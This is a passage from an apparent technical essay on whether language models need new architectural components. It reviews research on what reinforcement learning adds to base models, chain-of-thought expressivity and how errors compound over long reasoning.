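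A value function, like the reward-predicting network in PPO, is the closest thing in existing AI to Harth's assessor. A good one could detect a wrong turn at step 10, before the model's answer is marked at step 1,000. GRPO does without a value function, so whether to use one is mainly a decision about training, and the function can be an ordinary transformer. Because it learns from rewards, it is least helpful on problems that are hard to mark, which is where Harth thinks models need the most help.

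In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people and called this one of their most fundamental problems, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He thought that more data, parameters and computation would still bring progress, but hardly the fundamental leaps of the previous decade. Transformer notes, for example, that a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The learner has also spent about 16 years seeing and moving around, so 50 hours understates the human total, but the gap remains enormous. Sutskever's diagnosis does not settle whether the remedy is a new architecture or better training.

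Yann LeCun proposes **world models**, which predict what will happen next, including what an action will lead to. His design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into a more abstract form, discarding unimportant detail, then predicts in that form rather than predicting every word or pixel. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. With a good world model, it could simulate actions first and waste fewer real attempts.

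This proposal combines a claim about architecture with one about training, and either could be right without the other. Some early evidence for it comes from a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned to move objects it had never seen before. So far, this kind of simulation works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract planning, such as breaking down the goal of entering a new market into smaller steps.

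The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to add explicit symbols, and promotes both world models and neurosymbolic AI in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a part that manipulates symbols according to exact rules. The network might read a contract, for instance, while the symbolic part works out which clauses apply. Here the dispute really is about architecture. Symbols written by hand can miss knowledge, though. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing infections, which left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

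François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning benchmark, advocates **program search**. Given a few examples of a puzzle, such a system looks for a short program, such as "reflect the picture, then colour the largest shape red", that turns each input into the right output. It then runs the program on a new case. A neural network can guide the search by suggesting which programs to try first. Since a language model can also write and run programs, software around the model might supply much of what this diagnosis calls for.

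**Learning after training** is missing because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, even though the model can use what it reads in a conversation. Harth thought this was probably an obstacle to absorbing new concepts, but treated it as a detail. A commenter thought it might be the main problem, and that thought assessment and sequential reasoning could be distractions. They argued that assessing thoughts does little good if a model is fundamentally limited in changing them.

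The transformer architecture allows developers to update a model's weights while it is in use. One participant in the same discussion said the obstacles were practical: serving one fixed model to everyone spreads the cost of training, businesses want predictable behaviour, and a model that learned from all its users might leak their secrets. Another replied that developers can already train add-ons amounting to 1.5% to 7% of a model's parameters, at negligible cost compared with pretraining.

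Researchers have since tried more direct methods. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team from six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded answers to practice problems. With ordinary training tools switched off, the model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as human learning does. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

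Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, may have built a more ambitious system, a model that updates its weights as it reads. Globes reported this in August 2026 in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, citing investors and outside experts. Sutskever did not comment.

Each diagnosis implies its own pattern of failure:

| What is missing | Where the problem mainly lies | What models should keep failing at |
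|---|---|---|
| Thought assessor (Harth) | Architecture | Problems whose answers are hard to check; forming new concepts |
| Value function | Training | Long tasks that receive only a final mark |
| Better generalisation (Sutskever) | Training, architecture or both | Skills for which they have seen few examples |
| World model (LeCun) | Both | Long plans that depend on cause and effect |
| Explicit symbols (Marcus) | Architecture | Applying a rule exactly in unfamiliar cases |
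| Program search (Chollet) | Architecture or surrounding software | Working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples |
| Learning after training | Training and cost | Long jobs in which they must absorb new knowledge |

These failures overlap, so researchers can rarely tell the cause of one just by observing it. If a model goes wrong partway through a month-long project, it may have misjudged its own ideas, misunderstood the consequences of its plan or failed to absorb what it learned in the first week. To find out which, researchers would have to supply one missing ability at a time and see whether the failure goes away.

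### Changes of mind since 2025

Marcus hasn't changed his position, and believes that others are starting to agree with him. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an older kind of network. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus treats the new remark as a retreat, but someone can expect a better architecture and still think the current one is good enough to reach AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does think so. In 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled, and that they would reach AGI.

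LeCun has built a company on his diagnosis. Byrnes, whom Harth thanks for the idea of dividing sequential reasoning into types, has changed his view of the facts more than his theory. In a February 2026 interview with Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes accepted that coding agents were an important development. But he was still working on "brain-like" AI, meaning systems that can invent science and technology from scratch the way human brains do, and he expected a different kind of reinforcement learning from that used in today's language models to become more important.

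Harth's comments from later in 2025 also show no change of view. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its time-horizon measurements, Harth denied that they measured the ability to do long tasks and predicted that the paper would not age well. Harth suggested testing instead whether models can identify which views on a non-formal topic make more sense.

*Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still doubts that transformers will become transformative AI, but now thinks it more likely that they will help researchers find the architecture that does. On that view, specialised design could be necessary and still arrive soon, because models without it would speed up the search.

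## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

On one version of the one-mechanism view, reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new. Since 2025, they have tried to tell the two apart by limiting what training can change, moving parts of a trained model's behaviour into its base model, and giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

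### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a model can improve its reasoning. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, but trained only 13 parameters. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%.

Their method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme version of LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes each of the network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to add to it. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA needs about 3 million parameters for a model of this size. TinyLoRA instead changes a weight matrix $W$ to

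$$W + U \Sigma M V^\top, \qquad \text{with } M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits $W$ into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest two. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which matrices throughout the network share. The correction can therefore strengthen, weaken or remix directions that $W$ already uses, but it can't add new ones.

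An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers takes up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text. That is too little to hold much mathematics, so nearly everything the model needs to solve the problems must come from its earlier training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mostly change the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

Training by imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. A model trained to copy worked solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, against 95% for reinforcement learning. A reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas a model that imitates a solution also has to learn its wording and other irrelevant detail.

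The 15-point gain may overstate the effect of the 13 numbers. Another table in the paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, taken from a different group's evaluation. Measured from that score, the gain would be only about three points. Differences in prompts or marking could explain why the two scores for the untrained model differ. If so, part of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form.

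Harder tests provide better evidence. On AIME 2024, training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 3.3% to 16.0%, and full training raised it to 20.0%. Small updates fell further short of full training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version that Alibaba had tuned for mathematics. Full training raised that model's score on the same test from 13.3% to 40.0%, while updates of 196 to about 100,000 parameters raised it to between 16.7% and 30.0%. Even the best small update missed more than a third of the gain from full training, though these scores are noisy because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

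### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how reinforcement learning changes what a model writes. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce the gain in the base model without training it.

In the main test, both models ran side by side on the same text. Where their most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token was used. The base model wrote the rest. Taking only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model raised the score to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model.

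| Change to the base model | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's own favourite wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's favourite wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Force "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | None |
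| Full reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often started calculating immediately. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training. The exact share is uncertain, because the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" brought a smaller gain.

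The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 tokens per answer from the trained model. The full trained network selected each of these tokens based on all the preceding text. The base model then continued from each one, so a single early choice could redirect the whole answer. The experiment shows that the gain depends on relatively few decisions, but it does not show that a simple rule could make them.

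Every simple rule that Zhang and colleagues tried failed. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so they forced the base model to write it at set points, such as when it started a new heading after a formula, and its score fell by more than half. They also examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times. Three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". The base model seems to lack the ability to pause at the right points.

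A rival explanation is that training only sharpens the base model's output, making its likely answers more likely. **Power sampling** imitates this without training. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, sharpening makes them about 84% and 16%. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du found that this brought base models close to the performance of models trained with GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

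In the new experiments, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three base models, and none on AIME. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most likely token scored 13.3%. The limit of 8,192 tokens may have hurt the method's results, since 22% of its AIME answers ended without a final result, up from 12%. Even so, a model's most likely answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and sharpening makes that answer even more likely.

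### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a network's internal state during a forward pass to push it towards some behaviour.

The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's transcripts into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity as it wrote them. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the base model produce that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answers. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to apply.

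For four models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model on three sets of mathematics problems. For four models that had instead learned by imitating DeepSeek's R1, steering recovered 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones.

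Control experiments help rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the model do worse than the plain base model. Keeping the vectors but picking the kind of behaviour at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The paper's title is a bit stronger than its evidence. Recovery was only 49% to 60% for the two larger reinforcement-learning models on the two harder problem sets, so much of what they learned remains unexplained. The vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's tokens, so they may carry some of its new skill. The low figure for imitation could mean that the vectors missed behaviours the base model does have, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

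People can elicit some reasoning from a model without training it further. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) let GPT-4.1 call itself in four roles: breaking down the question, recalling similar problems, examining the answer and backtracking. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. However, GPT-4.1 isn't a base model, and people supplied the structure that a model would otherwise have to learn through reinforcement learning.

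A higher score doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning improved. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the chain of thought mattered, they cut it off at different points and checked whether the model's answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the chain of thought mattered less after training than before. On tasks where it hardly mattered after training, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much. The chain of thought reliably became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, so the largest gains seemed to depend on written steps.

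### The pass@k dispute

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has. They compared base models with their trained versions. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched and then surpassed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern also held for programming and problems with images.

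Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is about 96%. The trained model's pass@256 is only 50%, because it never solves B.

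In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while pass@256 steadily fell. Trained models give less varied answers, which explains part of this decline but not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at high k.

Base models might guess the right number after enough attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also hard to produce by luck. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions and found them very likely, but they tested only two AIME problems.

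*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, which is less impressive given that its average success rate on them was already 23.5%. Judging it on one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most likely token, had understated its ability.

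Training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small model from outside the Qwen family, through 13 stages of training. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret this as elicitation, since the base model could already solve nearly all the problems.

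The researchers also tested whether the model got better at noticing errors. They planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage of training, so training hadn't given the model a clearer internal signal of a mistake. This mildly supports the view that models lack a thought assessor, but the model had improved by only three points, so there may have been little change to detect.

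Pass@k can also undervalue what training adds. The Qwen3-4B models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment followed Yue's pattern: the base and trained versions both solved about 61.5% of the AIME problems at 256 attempts. But the base model solved 67.5% when some of its tokens came from the trained model. The trained model's tokens therefore helped on problems that it rarely solved by itself, perhaps because its own answers were too similar. The improvement over the trained model is statistically significant, but the improvement over the base model alone narrowly isn't.

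### Can longer training teach new skills?

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. A project called ProRL soon claimed that it does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises ProRL as finding that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve some problems that their base models had failed to solve despite extensive sampling. But when a model has been trained on much of the web, it is hard to know whether a solution is new or was extremely rare before. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they know exactly what the model learned beforehand.

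Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained a model on functions that transform strings of text. If one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, applying both in turn changes "abc" to "cba" and then to "ccbbaa". They first taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

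The design of the training problems was essential. In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them. They think earlier studies found that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities because those studies tested models on tasks the base model already did well, which left little to learn.

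Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language of symbols, with rules such as "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". They first trained it to apply one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit on most of the test problems.

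The base model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 hardest. After training, the model could reliably solve the hardest kinds within 16 attempts. It had developed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they know the shortcuts were valid and weren't in the base model's training data. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single rules at about 12,500, which may be why shorter experiments find nothing new.

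This is the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues, but the base model already had every rule it needed and failed largely because it reached the token limit. Training gave it a more efficient way to use those rules, which could count as either a new skill or a rearrangement of old ones. A test on Qwen3-4B gave a similar result. After GRPO, the model could simplify logic circuits within 16 attempts in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 before training, and its shortcuts carried over to one type of problem that the training had never required.

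Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion from another controlled task. They taught a Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and the model that knew only the backward method at about 50%. The model that knew both learned which to use for each puzzle and reached at least 95%. No new method appeared in any run. However, the runs may have stopped too early, since training lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, though a step here isn't the same as a round in the symbol experiment.

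Results on ordinary mathematics also suggest that models learn to combine skills mainly when they practise combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. They also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising only the separate skills may not be enough for the combined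 task.

The resulting ability can be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on it could handle more numbers and write different kinds of formula than they had seen in training. But they remained weak at formulas that nest deeply on the right-hand side, even when these had no more levels of nesting than formulas they could write.

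### Where elicitation shades into teaching

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could acquire new abilities just by getting better at old ones. The chance of getting every step of a solution right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a pass@256 test. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it will complete the solution about once in 13 attempts.

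On this account, "elicitation" and "teaching" are partly labels for the same process at different distances from what the model can already do. This also explains why training problems can't be too hard for the model. GRPO needs at least one success to learn from, and a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus similarly: training sharpens what the model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

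Brief training on a teacher's solutions can help reinforcement learning extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@256 to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 such problems, trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions and then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability came partly from the teacher, so this doesn't show that rewards alone can produce it.

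Reinforcement learning may also create new features inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features that respond to reasoning. Most of the stable ones were present in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. Those 13 may have been present from the start but too weak to detect, just as a base model may be able to produce a solution that never appears in 1,024 attempts.

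### Small models, mostly Qwen

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero was about 20 times the size of the largest of them, and the leading laboratories don't publish their base models for comparison. In larger models, reinforcement learning could add either less new ability or more. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit, which suggests that they have more existing ability for training to elicit. But larger models also solve a wider range of hard problems at least occasionally, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

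The heavy use of Qwen is a bigger problem. Qwen models needed roughly ten times fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models to reach the same score, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If it had memorised some of the answers, a tiny update could help it recall them, which would look like improved reasoning. High pass@k scores for Qwen base models would be suspect for the same reason.

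Outsiders often can't check for contamination. According to *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), many developers release only the trained model, without the base version or the training problems. Zhang and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their own training data, but they couldn't remove anything Qwen had been trained on earlier. The artificial tasks avoid contamination but are much simpler than real research.

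These experiments also focus mainly on mathematics. Yue and colleagues included programming and images, but hardly any of the experiments cover long projects or questions without a definite answer. Most also used far less training than the leading laboratories can run, so failing to find new skills is weaker evidence than finding them.

### Why a small change cuts both ways

Reinforcement learning needs to change little in the base model, which supports the one-mechanism view. A useful update can fit in 26 bytes and needs no new component, and the base model still produces most of the text. The steering results also weaken the case for a separate thought assessor, because they suggest that base models can already check their work and backtrack, and mainly need to learn when to do so.

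But if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model limits what training can achieve. More training would bring a model's first attempt closer to its best attempt out of hundreds, and then stop helping. Theory gives this concern some support. As *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports, Foster and colleagues showed that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already produces the desired answers often enough.

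The limit may still be far off. Zhang's trained Qwen3-4B solved 19.8% of the AIME problems on the first attempt in the larger run, while its base model solved 61.6% within 256 attempts. Perfect elicitation would about triple the score without teaching the model anything new. Yue and colleagues found a similar gap of more than 40 points for all six training algorithms they compared.

Developers can also raise the limit by pretraining a better base model or by training a model to imitate a stronger one. In Yue's tests, a model that had learned from R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. The best model has no stronger model to copy, so progress at the frontier depends more on whether reinforcement learning can create abilities by itself. The experiments with strings and symbols show that it can, at least when the new ability combines old ones. In both experiments,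 the researchers had already taught the model all the basic operations, so neither tests whether a model can invent a new one.

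## Whether a few steps can become thousands

The experiments with strings and symbols showed that models can learn to chain operations they already know, but the one-mechanism view is right only if they can chain thousands of steps. Whether they can depends on what a transformer can compute by writing down its steps, and on whether it can reach an answer before errors ruin a long chain.

### What written steps add

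A model that answers immediately must finish its work in a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Suppose it reads a list of hundreds of swaps among five cups and must say where each cup ended up. It seems necessary to apply the swaps in order, and there may be far more swaps than layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs of this limit. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel. Adding up a list of numbers is in this class, because a circuit can work on the whole list at once. Tracking the cups and finding out whether a route connects two points in a network are almost certainly outside it, though the proofs rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

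How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with $n$, the length of the input:

| Written steps | If the input has 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | 1,000 | Tasks like tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| A fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of $n$ |

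A few written steps add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute because so few chains of that length are possible. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth circuit could try them all at once. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can carry out any computation that a computer can.

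The proofs for longer chains typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer, using the tokens it has written as memory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the related result that a transformer of fixed depth can, with $T$ written steps, compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on shuffling problems like the one with the cups, and on two other tasks that seem to require serial work. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but networks that didn't needed a great many layers or failed completely.

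These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. Several of the proofs also assume a slightly idealised transformer. Even with the right weights, the number of steps can be impractical, since $n^2$ steps for a 10,000-token input means writing 100 million tokens.

Even so, the theorems limit what a supporter of specialised design can claim. If a thought assessor's work takes polynomial time, a transformer could in principle do the same work by writing out its steps. Anyone who thinks a separate part is necessary therefore has to argue that transformers won't learn to do this, or that it would take too much computation.

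### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can also spend computation on many separate attempts and choose among the answers. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a task on which this works very badly. The model reads a scrambled list of the links in a network made of two unconnected pieces. It is given a starting point and two possible destinations, and must say which destination is connected to the starting point.

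In the simplest version, each piece is a single line of $L$ links. The researchers assume that the model can look up one point's neighbours per written step. The model can then always find the answer in $L - 1$ steps, but with $(L-2)/2$ steps or fewer it does no better than chance. Taking a majority vote over extra attempts doesn't help, because each attempt is still no better than a random guess.

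A harder version contains a series of junctions, each with a short route, a longer route and a dead end. Small transformers trained only on examples of the shortest route couldn't tell which way to go and in effect guessed. With $d$ junctions, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in $3 \times 4^{d-1}$, or 1 in 768 for five junctions. A developer would need more than 500 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and each further junction would multiply this number by four. A transformer trained to search, trying another route when one failed, solved the five-junction problems in a single longer chain.

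Mirtaheri and colleagues also took a model trained on examples of routes but not of backtracking, and repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own answers that passed a check. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. On three-junction problems, the share of answers with a valid route rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds. The model's chains also grew longer, as R1-Zero's did, although the training did not reward length.

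Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens before they did better than chance, and extra attempts helped only after that. But these networks are an extreme case, and even here separate attempts eventually became the better use of additional computation. Long chains also take more computation per token, because the total a transformer needs grows with the square of the text's length.

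### What models manage without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write a chain of thought before answering. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. It had the same success rate on questions for which OpenAI's older o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

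This time horizon has doubled about every 373 days, compared with 182 days in METR's measurements of software agents that can write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. But the difference in speed is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the slower trend, 167 to 691 days, includes 182.

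The three-minute figure is also rough. The researchers had no human times for many benchmarks, so they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions test factual recall, which requires little reasoning. But answering immediately is unnatural for a reasoning model, so better prompting might raise the figure.

### How errors compound

A common objection to long chains is that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the result, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, and half of all chains survive to

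$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model needs a per-step success rate $p$ of about 0.84 to reach 4 steps and about 0.9993 to reach 1,000. Its error rate per step must therefore fall from 16% to 0.07%, a 230-fold cut.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model that gets 99% of steps right reaches 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right reaches 693. The improvement is less than one percentage point on a single-step benchmark, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

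Checking has a similar effect. If a model catches and repairs 90% of its errors, it can manage about ten times as many steps. A model that could manage 4 steps would manage 43. A second check of the same quality would raise that to about 435, and a third to more than 4,000.

This assumes that each check catches 90% of the errors the previous one missed. A model that rereads its own work may overlook the same error every time, which is one reason to consider a separate checking component. Repairs can also introduce new errors.

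The assumption that any error makes the final answer wrong is too pessimistic for much reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) applies the formula to single tokens. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, it will write 10,000 tokens without an error less than once in 20,000 attempts. Yet R1 often writes thousands of tokens, including false starts, and still solves most AIME problems, so many of its errors evidently don't prevent it from reaching the right answer.

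How much harm an error does depends on the task. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the total error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. Suppose every step adds one unit of error. If each step also halves the error from earlier steps, the total never exceeds two units. If the earlier error carries over unchanged, 1,000 steps produce 1,000 units, and if it doubles at each step, it soon makes the result worthless. Similarly, a person following written directions may never recover from one wrong turn, but they can keep correcting their course if they can see their destination.

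### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how far models can get when they only have to carry out a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model made a mistake in carrying out the steps.

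Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single step.

Models also became less accurate as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier total, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the same models made. They call this effect **self-conditioning**, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

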